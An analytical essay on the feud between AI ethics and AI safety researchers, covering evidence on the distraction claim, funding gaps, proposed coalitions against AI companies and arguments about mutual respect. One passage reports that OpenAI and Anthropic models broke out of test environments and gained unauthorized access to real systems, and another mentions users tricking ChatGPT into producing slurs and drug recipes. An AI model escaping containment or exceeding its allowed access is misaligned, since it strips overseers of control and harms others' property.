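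ChatGPT is the most obvious of those causes. Grunewald tried to allow for it with a statistical model in which general interest in AI drives interest in both extinction and present harms. Most of the remaining effects were too small to distinguish from zero. One standard deviation more interest in existential risk was associated with 0.3 standard deviations less interest in copyright, but 0.3 more in the Algorithmic Justice League. Grunewald considered this weak evidence, since the model probably left out other influences and most searches for "copyright" have nothing to do with AI. His indicators are strong evidence against a collapse of interest in AI ethics, but they don't rule out that this interest would have grown even faster without the letters.

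Friedrich ran an experiment the same year, asking 82 people about both kinds of risk and varying which came first. People who began with AI safety did not rate AI bias as less important. They were no less willing to support funding for research on bias, and they supported policies against it slightly more, with an effect of 0.23. Starting with bias had no significant effect on support for AI safety. A sample this small cannot measure such effects with any precision, and people who have just called AI dangerous may simply want their next answer to be consistent.

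### Larger experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

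The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The 0.12-point increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

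One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction (P = 0.051). In the third study, which Hoes and Gilardi designed partly to check the first two, people who had read about existential risk rated it 0.11 points higher. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one.

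*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post from the AI safety side, welcomed the finding. It pointed out that Hoes had announced the finding with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom", and argued that if Hoes was biased, it was against the AI safety side's concerns.

These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But participants could give every harm a high score, whereas a newspaper editor with limited space who runs a story about extinction may drop one about sentencing software. The experiments also tested the effect of reading five headlines once, while the critics were complaining about months of coverage.

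The risk of extinction may not attract enough public concern to take much away from other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found support for the view that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This gives AI safety campaigners a reason of their own to talk about present harms.

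### Lawmakers' time

Legislators can ignore what the public worries about, so the survey experiments are weak evidence about policy. Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians had done. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but granted that there may be some trade-offs. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

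Their examples show that politicians still acted on present harms when extinction was in the news, but not that attention to extinction took nothing away from that work. Legislators spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and nobody knows what they would have done with that time otherwise. An executive order can also easily cover both kinds of harm, because its drafters can always add another section.

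An international summit has a more rigid agenda. Grunewald counted three of the four roundtables on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 as related to existential risk, and he accepted this as some evidence of crowding out. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of air pollution. This may justify the organisers' choice, but those sessions still went to the futurists' subject.

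According to Brookings, policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit in 2025. Presentists could welcome this only if the time went to present harms, and it could equally go to promoting the industry. In Häggström's model, C, the total attention to AI's effects on society, can shrink as well as grow. If it fell by 30 per cent, a field that had half of it would need more than 71 per cent of what was left to keep the same amount of attention.

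### Money and people

Funding for AI safety has grown rapidly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on course to commit more than $1 billion that year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and the list counts some money twice.

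The nearest equivalent for present harms is much smaller. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced in October 2025 that ten foundations would spend the $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, on subjects including labour, democracy and education. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the coalition gave $8 million to 12 organisations in its first pooled grants and set aside $10 million for an open call. DAIR and the AI Now Institute, two of the industry's best-known critics, received $500,000 each. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, to a new research organisation called Resolution, was $160 million, 320 times what each of them received.

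The true gap is probably smaller than the difference between these figures. The foundations behind Humanity AI also make grants separately, and neither total includes most government and university research. The fields are also hard to separate. Manifund counts $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation as AI safety money, though one of the foundation's concerns is how AI affects young people.

Even a very large funding gap would not show that AI safety had taken money from AI ethics. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and its other causes include global health and farm animal welfare. If it stopped funding AI safety, the money would more plausibly go to malaria nets than to audits of sentencing software. So most of its AI safety money seems to be money that AI ethics would not otherwise have received. Humanity AI also announced its $500 million while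 AI safety funding was already rising steeply.

The distraction claim is more plausible for people than for money, because a graduate student who joins one field usually won't work in the other. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to pay higher salaries to compete for talent, and has hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington. A well-funded neighbouring field can make it harder for AI ethics groups to recruit staff or reach officials, even if it takes none of their grants.

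There is little direct evidence on whether attention to one kind of harm takes it from the other, but the amount of research is not fixed. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports that leading AI conferences accepted 1,278 papers on responsible AI in 2024, up 28.8 per cent from 992 in 2023. With that growth, a group of topics that made up 70 per cent of those papers in 2023 could have fallen to just over 54 per cent in 2024 with no drop in its number of papers.

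### The complaint in reverse

Futurists complain in turn that dwelling on present harms leads people to neglect catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues report a fear among AI safety researchers that working only on algorithmic harms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price makes the argument at length in reply to Nature's editors. He starts from a rule of risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that threatens the species. The editors would have needed extraordinary confidence to dismiss the danger, and many leading AI scientists disagreed with them.

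This is a good reply to a demand that people stop talking about extinction. It is a weaker reply to Brookings, which asked only that policymakers spend most of their time on other things, because a rule about what to take seriously does not determine how much time to spend on it. Price accepts that finite time and money force choices, and wants a single community that works on both kinds of risk. The rule does weaken the asteroid comparison. Price notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues supports this.

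Häggström expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came "overwhelmingly" from AI ethics. He found little from AI safety beyond an occasional snide remark and comparisons such as one by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. Hinton said the prospect of machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence was a more serious threat than bias, but added that bias also needs urgent attention. Häggström complains that two critics of AI safety, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, quoted Hinton but left out what he added about bias.

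Häggström works mainly in AI safety, and he based this finding on his reading and conversations with AI safety colleagues rather than on a count. It may well be right, but it doesn't show that AI safety researchers are more generous. Their field has more money, so they have less reason to ask their rivals to step aside. They can also belittle the other side's concerns without asking for silence, and Bristow and colleagues cite cases in which AI safety researchers dismissed those concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status.

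Grunewald came to think that the factions should argue about the size of the risks rather than about distraction, since agreement on the risks would end that dispute. Someone who is sure that AI cannot cause extinction will think time spent on that risk is wasted even if AI ethics loses nothing by it, so evidence that both fields are growing will not change that person's mind.

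## Uniting against a shared opponent

Factions that disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction might still agree on who is making things worse, and they could resist that opponent without either side changing its mind about the future. Baum's intellectualists were an early candidate for this opponent, but few researchers fit the description, and later writers named opponents who are easier to find.

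Gideon Futerman, who came to AI from the politics of solar geoengineering, argued in 2023 that the shared opponent is the few companies building the most powerful AI, because their decisions affect everyone and they answer to almost nobody. *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Transformer, named the technology industry's lobbying against regulation as the opponent. Häggström named the accelerationists, who oppose slowing or regulating AI.

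These opponents overlap, but the same person or company can be an enemy in one version and an ally in another.

| | Futerman: unaccountable AI companies | Transformer: lobbying against regulation | Häggström: accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading AI company that asks for regulation | Opponent | Opponent only if it lobbies the other way in private | Opponent if it races ahead anyway |
| A professor with no stake in the industry who argues against regulation | Not an opponent | Not an opponent | Opponent |
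| A safety researcher employed by a leading AI company | Works for the opponent | Possible ally | Possible ally |

Transformer had the most concrete evidence. Its writer, a member of the AI safety community, accepted that safety groups were spending more on policy work in Washington but thought the sums were tiny compared with the industry's. Meta had 30 lobbyists working on AI and IBM had about ten. Two thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. The article also suggested that the industry benefits from the quarrel between the factions. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, had urged people to focus on current problems rather than "speculative future risks", which is what many presentists say. His remark was convenient for Meta, but it doesn't show that he meant to set the factions against each other.

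The quarrel can help the industry even if nobody intends it to. The ethicist Wendell Wallach gave an example in Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023). When Senator Chris Murphy wrote about ChatGPT that "Something is coming. We aren't ready", AI researchers and ethicists told him that he misunderstood the technology and was worrying about the wrong things. Murphy answered that such criticism discourages people like him from joining the conversation. Wallach wanted the critics of AI to stop fighting each other, but he didn't name a shared opponent. He thought the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft meant well but were torn between their shareholders and a sincere wish to do right.

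### Futerman's argument

Futerman tried to show that the factions' deepest disagreement doesn't matter for politics. Many AI ethics researchers regard language models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Bender, Gebru and their co-authors coined in 2021 for systems that string likely words together without understanding them. Many AI safety researchers think superintelligence is close. Futerman held that both groups should want the same thing, and his reasoning has five steps:

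1. AI can harm people only if somebody builds it and gives it power, so the harm comes from human choices.
2. A very small number of companies make most of those choices, with little oversight.
3. If AI is a stochastic parrot, these companies do harm by putting unreliable systems in charge of important things, and their talk of AGI excuses the damage. If superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's lives.
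4. In either case the remedy is to curb the companies' power by slowing or stopping research on ever larger and more general models, deflating the hype and increasing public scrutiny.
5. The factions can therefore campaign for this remedy together without settling what AI will become.

His proposed methods included controls on computing power, competition law, copyright suits and legal liability for what AI systems produce. He thought AI ethics had been right about corporate power and was better at tempering hype, while AI safety brought urgency and a reason to intervene in research before a product exists. He cited a precedent from his own field, where he said much smaller coalitions had held back solar geoengineering for at least a decade. The comparison makes AI campaigners' prospects look better than they are, since few companies had a financial stake in geoengineering.

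The fourth step drew the most important objection. A critic pointed out that if superintelligence is not a threat, the expected harm from AI is much smaller, and the benefits of developing it are more likely to outweigh the harm. Wind farms harm some wildlife, but that alone is no reason to oppose them. The critic added that a danger such as connecting AI to nuclear weapons calls for a rule about nuclear weapons, not a halt to AI research.

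Suppose, for illustration, that continued AI development would bring benefits of 100 and present-day harms of 40, and that a catastrophe would do harm of 10,000. A targeted rule on uses such as sentencing software would cut the present-day harms to 10 and reduce the benefits by 5. With or without the rule, the presentist puts the probability of catastrophe at zero and the futurist puts it at 5 per cent.

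| | Value to the presentist | Value to the futurist |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 60 | −440 |
| Targeted rule | 85 | −415 |
| Halt to development | 0 | 0 |

The presentist and the futurist both prefer the targeted rule to no rule, so they have reason to work together against lobbyists who want none. But the futurist would much rather have a halt, which the presentist likes least. If the only options were a halt and no new rules, this presentist would side with the lobbyists.

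Futerman replied that the harm might not be much smaller without superintelligence, because even a stupid system could cause a catastrophe if a government put it in charge of nuclear weapons. He also observed that AI ethics researchers were in practice more opposed to AI development than AI safety researchers, the reverse of what the objection implies. But his main answer was that he was addressing only people who already think the risks of the present course are too high. For them, whatever their reasons, he saw little practical difference between regarding AI as a stochastic parrot and regarding it as a potential superintelligence.

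With this reply, the argument works only for presentists who think present harms alone outweigh the benefits, as some do. The presentist in the example also thinks the risks are too high, but wants a rule on sentencing software and doesn't object to further research. "Too high" can mean that the technology should stop or that particular uses need fixing, and step four relies on the first meaning.

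Another critic doubted that companies were the right target, arguing that the United States and China both treated AI as a core national interest and that no campaign had ever persuaded two rival superpowers to give up a militarily useful technology. Futerman cited the regulation of biological weapons as a possible counterexample and argued that only a few private firms, not armies, could then build transformative AI. That was a fair description of 2023, but governments have since taken a closer interest. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the Trump administration is keen to win a race with Chinese AI companies. A coalition that defeated the companies might then face opposition from governments that want those companies to win.

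Others feared that a coalition would dilute each side's aims, or make its members less candid because some honest opinions would embarrass their allies. Futerman had not proposed a merger, and one defender pointed out that each side could continue its own work and lend only some of its people to the common campaign. The worry about candour is harder to dismiss, because an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction likely would have to decide how often to mention it in front of allies who consider the idea company propaganda.

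### Three camps, three possible alliances

Häggström describes the debate as a triangle of AI ethics, AI safety and accelerationism. Any two of these camps can ally against the third, and he found that people had proposed or tried all three alliances.

AI ethics researchers and accelerationists can unite to deny that AI threatens humanity's survival. They did so at the Munk Debate in June 2023, where Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark. Häggström called the partnership awkward. Mitchell and LeCun agreed about extinction risk, but accelerationists want companies to be free to race ahead, and most AI ethics researchers do not.

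Häggström favours pairing AI ethics with AI safety, since people in both camps think AI carries serious risks and want developers to be more careful. He takes his argument from the blogger Scott Alexander. In December 2022, users were tricking the newly released ChatGPT into producing racist slurs and drug recipes, which OpenAI had tried to prevent. Alexander concluded that the leading companies did not know how to control their AIs, and that until they did, neither people who wanted less racist AI nor people who feared being killed by it would get what they wanted.

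This argument is better than it may seem, because it identifies a shared problem as well as a shared opponent. But AI ethics researchers are not always concerned about a lack of control. If a company had perfect control over software that denies people loans, these researchers would still object to what the software does.

The remaining pairing, AI safety with accelerationism, seemed absurd to Häggström until he read Torres. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the movement to build AGI grew out of a family of ideologies whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these movements want to enhance human beings, spread intelligence through space, prepare for superhuman machines, do good by calculation or give great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the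 values behind AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics persist in the movement, and that talk of "safety" helps AGI's builders evade accountability. They want researchers to drop AGI and work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

If Torres is right, AI ethics has no ally in AI safety. According to Häggström, Torres thinks that even safety researchers who now call for a slowdown cannot be trusted, because they will join the accelerationists in the race to superintelligence once they believe they have solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Torres regards that race as a Western and colonial project that can bring nothing good.

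Häggström concedes part of this. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept racing to develop AI. Until about 2022, many people in AI safety also treated talk of slowing AI as nearly taboo because they feared seeming like Luddites. He mainly objects to how Gebru and Torres argue. He accuses them of digging up links between AI safety and discredited ideas, which he calls "grievance archaeology", and of offering no way forward except to blame capitalism and TESCREAL. These criticisms may be fair, but they don't address Torres's prediction about what safety researchers will do later.

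Ozy Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that sharing unusual assumptions doesn't put people on the same side. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths. Brennan agrees that both men expect AI to shape the future more than almost anything else, and that both think minds descended from ours could spread to other stars. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, about voting and free speech for example, and nobody concludes that they are secretly allies. Many effective altruists also worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

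Brennan also notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky therefore want much the same thing for now, whatever the origins of their ideas. Torres's prediction may still come true, because Yudkowsky argues for a pause on the grounds that nobody knows how to build a safe AGI, and that could change. An alliance between them would then end, but it might have lasted decades by then.

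Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* divides the debate differently, into doomsayers, reformers and warriors, with people in AI companies on more than one side. The warriors talk about national security and competition with China, some sincerely and others for money. An executive who supports regulation can still be an opponent, because expensive rules may protect large firms from smaller rivals. The article proposes mostly familiar limits on corporate power, along with a publicly run alternative to corporate AI. These remedies resemble Futerman's but do not include a halt to research, so the presentist in the earlier example could support them.

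### What extinction talk is worth to a company

Many presentists think that warnings of extinction help to sell AI. If they are right, AI safety advocates are helping to advertise the shared opponent's products. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the term to AI companies' warnings. On this view, the warnings imply that anything powerful enough to destroy humanity must be worth an enormous investment, and they give conscientious people a reason to build it before somebody worse does.

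In an interview described in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru similarly accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of marketing faulty systems as "all-knowing" and lobbying to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. As Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Focal News' *UW's Emily Bender* (2026) reported that Bender was still warning that hype was steering regulators towards hypothetical risks.

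Some people who take the danger seriously accept part of this criticism. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, the journalist Casey Newton (2026) calls AI companies "flawed messengers" whom people can reasonably accuse of marketing, shifting blame and regulatory capture. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, still thinks the public should heed their warnings.

The criticism mixes a claim about motives with a claim about effects. The claim about motives is weak for people who quit their jobs to warn others. Fortune reported that Coxon denied his posts about leaving Anthropic were a "marketing stunt". His accusations would also be a strange way to promote the company, and Jacobin grants that he is sincere.

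Sincere warnings can still have the effect that Seymour describes. Measuring it would require comparing how investors and customers respond to warnings of extinction with how they respond to ordinary boasts about a product. The critics cited here offer no such comparison. Investors put large sums into AI companies while executives were warning of extinction, but they might have invested just as much without the warnings, because the products were improving.

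Fortune reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These incidents look like an early loss of control to futurists and like a faulty product harming other people's property to presentists. Both can want the companies to be legally liable. Liability is one of the measures Futerman proposed, and Gebru accuses executives of trying to escape it.

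### Safety researchers inside the companies

The greatest difficulty for Futerman's version is that many people in AI safety work for the companies he opposes or depend on their money. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have long presented their company as the more careful of the two. The OpenAI Foundation funds AI safety work. In the other direction, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. An AI ethics researcher whom Futerman invites into a coalition against OpenAI may reasonably question whether the other members oppose the company.

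AI ethics has had such ties too. Crawford worked for Microsoft when she wrote about AI's "white guy problem". Gebru co-led an ethics team at Google until the company dismissed her after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Her case shows that employees can criticise the industry from inside, but that doing so can end in dismissal.

The resignations of autumn 2026 made it easier to separate AI safety from the companies. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on safety, so he was criticising an enterprise he had directly contributed to. David Robinson worked on safety at OpenAI, where he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in October after three and a half years and wrote in *The Atlantic*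 that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's description of OpenAI's method as trial and error, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its guardrails. He said this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. A presentist who studies algorithmic bias could make the same complaint about software that a company tests on the public, without holding any view on superintelligence.

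Others agreed with the critics and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. A presentist might see this as proof that people in AI safety will never break with their employers, but someone in the field could answer that a company with no plan badly needs the people trying to make one.

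Bengio took up this dilemma on 8 October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced (Bengio, 2026). He acknowledges that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with getting the next model ready to ship. He rejects the argument that America must beat China, and each company's belief that it must beat its rivals. He quotes Coxon's account of former colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down, making their own work as safe as they could.

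If many safety researchers followed his advice, Futerman's coalition would be much easier to form, but the companies might be left to people who worry less. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much influence the insiders have, which Bengio and Hubinger evidently judge differently.

The letter also shows how hard it can be to recognise an opponent. Bengio had briefed the United Nations Security Council the week before, and he writes that Altman and Amodei gave speeches there "very similar to mine". He says the companies are asking for government regulation, though he doubts it will come in time. Transformer's version of the strategy, which opposes lobbying against regulation, hardly applies to a company that publicly asks for regulation and keeps racing. Futerman's version still applies, because his complaint was about power, not what executives say they want.

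Gebru would probably find Bengio's alternative no better. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) quotes her May 2023 post saying that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with TESCREAL. By 2026 Bengio was urging people to quit the companies she criticises and inviting them to join organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to that work. But Gebru and Torres had asked researchers to stop trying to build all-purpose systems, so a different owner would not by itself meet their objection.

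### What a common enemy does to rivals

Social psychologists have studied whether hostile groups make peace when they need each other. In the classic experiment, run in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys of about eleven into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and made them compete for prizes. The boys were soon trading insults, raiding each other's cabins and burning flags. Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not reduce the hostility.

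The researchers then set what Sherif called superordinate goals, which both groups wanted and neither could reach alone. The boys had to find a fault in the camp's water supply, pool their money to rent a film and pull a stalled truck with a rope. They went back to insults after the first joint task, but the hostility faded over several days. The Eagles' share of the Rattlers' friendship choices rose from about 6 to 36 per cent, and the Rattlers' share of the Eagles' choices rose from about 8 to 23 per cent.

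At a camp in 1949, Sherif had boys from two hostile groups play softball together against outsiders, and hostility between the groups fell. But he avoided this method in 1954 because it makes peace between two groups by starting a larger conflict with a third.

These studies support working together more than sharing an opponent, and they suggest that a single open letter or campaign would not be enough. But the boys had no real disagreement beyond the contest the researchers had arranged. They all wanted the truck to start, whereas a presentist and a futurist who both want to restrain OpenAI may want different things from it.

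The psychologist Gina Perry later questioned the research. Her book *The Lost Boys* (2018) describes a 1953 camp that Sherif abandoned because the boys, who had made friends before he divided them, would not turn on each other. They came to suspect that the staff were behind the pranks meant to set them at odds. The experimenters had become the shared opponent, as Transformer hoped the industry would.

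Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg (2000) ran a later experiment that is closer to the situation of two research fields, using university students of humanities and of mathematics and science. The students favoured their own side most when the researchers had them think of themselves only as members of the university, and less when they kept both their field and the university in mind. People seem to resent a common identity that threatens to replace their own, which is a reason to prefer Futerman's loose coalition to a single field.

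How long such unity lasts is harder to study in a camp of a few weeks, but public opinion offers a rough guide. In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51 per cent just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90 per cent two weeks after them, then fell back to about 50 per cent within two years. Support for a president is not the same as friendship between factions, but it shows that even a very frightening enemy may unite people only for a year or two. Unlike most enemies, AI companies can also weaken the coalition against them by changing their behaviour. A company that fixed its biased products but continued towards superintelligence would give presentists less reason to stay in the coalition, while futurists would have less reason to stay if a company stopped short of superintelligence but went on selling biased software.

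## Mutual respect and the case for refusing reconciliation

Mutual respect may be harder to achieve than it seems, because people who call for it may mean any of three things, and the factions disagree about which one is missing. It seems like the easiest of the four strategies because the factions only have to treat each other well while they keep disagreeing, without campaigning together as they would in an alliance.

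Civility means being polite, without mockery or insults. Taking the other side's arguments seriously means stating them fairly and answering the strongest version. Giving credit means acknowledging what the other side has already done and the risks its members took. A person can do one of these without the others. Ng was civil about committees on AI risk but didn't want to sit on one. Hinton said that bias needs urgent attention, but several AI ethics researchers wanted to know why he had kept quiet when Google was getting rid of their colleagues.

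### How hostility feeds itself

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas point out that some of the most heartfelt criticism of the March 2023 pause letter came from researchers who were also trying to protect society from AI. They think such quarrels grow through ideological sorting, in which people's opinions cluster into mutually exclusive groups. Suppose that everyone who fears extinction also opposes open-source models and has no interest in bias. Anyone who hears a person express one of these opinions can then guess the rest, and soon treats that person as a type. People with a mixture of views fit neither type and are listened to less, although they are the ones who could explain each side to the other.

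Labels make this worse. Bristow and colleagues object to the names for the camps and also to "misalignment", the usual AI safety term for a system that does not do what people want. The word can sound like a euphemism to someone who has been denied a job or a loan by biased software.

A disagreement about facts can also turn into a disagreement about honesty. A researcher who thinks uncontrollable AI is impossible will look for another reason why intelligent people keep warning about it, and money or status is an easy one to find. A researcher who finds the danger obvious will look for similar motives in people who dismiss it. Each then hears about the other's suspicions and has a new reason to be angry.

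The research on sorting that Bristow and colleagues cite is about civil wars and political parties, so it may not apply to academics. Some evidence suggests that AI researchers are less sorted than their quarrel makes them seem. In the survey for *Studying People to Study AI*, 77 of 93 researchers identified with more than one of four areas: technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative. Researchers across these areas also largely agreed on how serious four risks were, including biased decisions and human extinction. But the team recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which attracts people from both communities, so the survey probably missed many of the most hostile researchers.

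### Five suggestions and the evidence for them

One of Bristow and colleagues' five suggestions for building bridges is to create holistic institutions, in which different teams or departments handle different concerns. A government could then assign bias and extinction to separate offices without deciding which matters more. Their example is a roadmap by Danielle Allen and colleagues for strengthening existing agencies to deal with AI, which is a plan rather than a record of results. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when separate groups handle fairness and alignment, they may never work out how the two interact, and each may reinvent methods the other already has. Somebody must also set each office's budget, which would restart the argument about priorities.

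There is more evidence on broad collaborations, but it is mixed. Bristow and colleagues point to a policy group at the Institute for Advanced Study and to open letters on subjects such as deepfakes. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI*, one researcher said of the two communities that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same". The researchers liked having a shared conference, but one felt it still leaned towards AI safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another said the attempt at bridging "didn't quite work this year". There were only 17 interviews, but they were mostly with people already interested in research on human subjects, and even this fairly sympathetic group had reservations.

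The same study found an obstacle to mutual respect that politeness can't remove. Technical researchers showed a weaker preference than sociotechnical ones for methods that involve people, such as testing a safeguard with users, over methods that don't, such as automated benchmarks. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was "easier to manipulate than quantitative ones". A researcher who doesn't count interviews as evidence won't take seriously a colleague's careful interviews with ten people harmed by an AI system. The study also warns against "human-washing", its term for including human subjects superficially so that research looks valid, and a safety team that added a token interview study would be showing only superficial respect.

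Bristow and colleagues also want researchers to test contested claims empirically where they can. Researchers have already tested the distraction claim, and experiments have found that reading about extinction does not make people care less about present harms. Evidence may still not narrow the larger disagreement. Bristow and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for questions whose answers could change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found, which would have an answer by 2030, was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. The sceptics were mainly skilled forecasters, and AI ethics researchers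 might have been even harder to persuade.

A "surprising validator" is someone who publicly agrees with the other side or criticises their own. Bristow and colleagues give the example of Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who rebuked people for dismissing harms short of extinction. They cite a 2014 article in which Edward Glaeser and Cass Sunstein argued that people discount corrections from opponents but may listen to somebody they expected to agree with them. Hoes was also a surprising validator, having disparaged "sci-fi doom" while reporting that it did not distract people. Surprising validators can lose their influence if they criticise their own side too often. A safety researcher who sides with AI ethics every month soon stops surprising anybody, and colleagues may begin to count that person as an opponent.

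The last suggestion is to give the public a say through democratic processes. The Collective Intelligence Project, for example, has held assemblies in which people consider which AI risks should come first. This is the only one of the five suggestions that tries to provide a fair procedure for deciding between the factions, which is what they most obviously lack. However, an advisory assembly does not control grants or laws. OpenAI and Meta have paid for or run some of the other projects on Bristow and colleagues' list, and a presentist who regards those companies as the problem has little reason to accept the results.

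For institutions, validators and assemblies, Bristow and colleagues offer examples and plausible reasons, but no measurement of whether hostility fell.

### Bender's refusal

Emily Bender rejected the idea that there was anything to repair. In July 2023 she argued that "schism" implies a single group that later split, and that the researchers who studied algorithmic harms and the people who feared superintelligence had never been one group. Whether they were affects what each side owes the other. Former colleagues who have fallen out may owe each other a hearing, but scholars with an established subject do not obviously owe one to newcomers with a different theory and a great deal of money.

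History alone cannot justify refusing reconciliation, since strangers can cooperate too. Bender's other reasons support refusal better. Bristow and colleagues cite the same post for her view that the AI safety side's concerns have no value, and for her explanation of why elites hold them. She wrote that AI would probably harm elites last. On this account, people who fear extinction wrongly consider it the most important AI disaster because it is the only one that could affect them.

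Bender and Alex Hanna extended the argument in *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a KQED interview about their book *The AI Con*. "Doomers" expect AI to kill everyone and "boosters" expect it to solve every problem, but both believe it is coming soon and nobody can stop it. Bender called the two views "the same position with just a different twist at the end". Hanna added that many doomers and boosters move in the same circles, and that people who work on alignment inside the industry aren't against building AI.

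If Bender is right about the danger, mutual respect does harm. Every joint panel lends credibility to a false alarm, the companies benefit from the alarm, and people whom AI is already hurting wait longer for help. We don't expect doctors to find common ground with people who sell a fake cure. The critics of AI safety would also give up more than they gained, because criticism is one of the few forms of power available to people with little money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging, accept that confrontation can be productive. It can reveal who decides what counts as "real" safety work and how money influences that decision.

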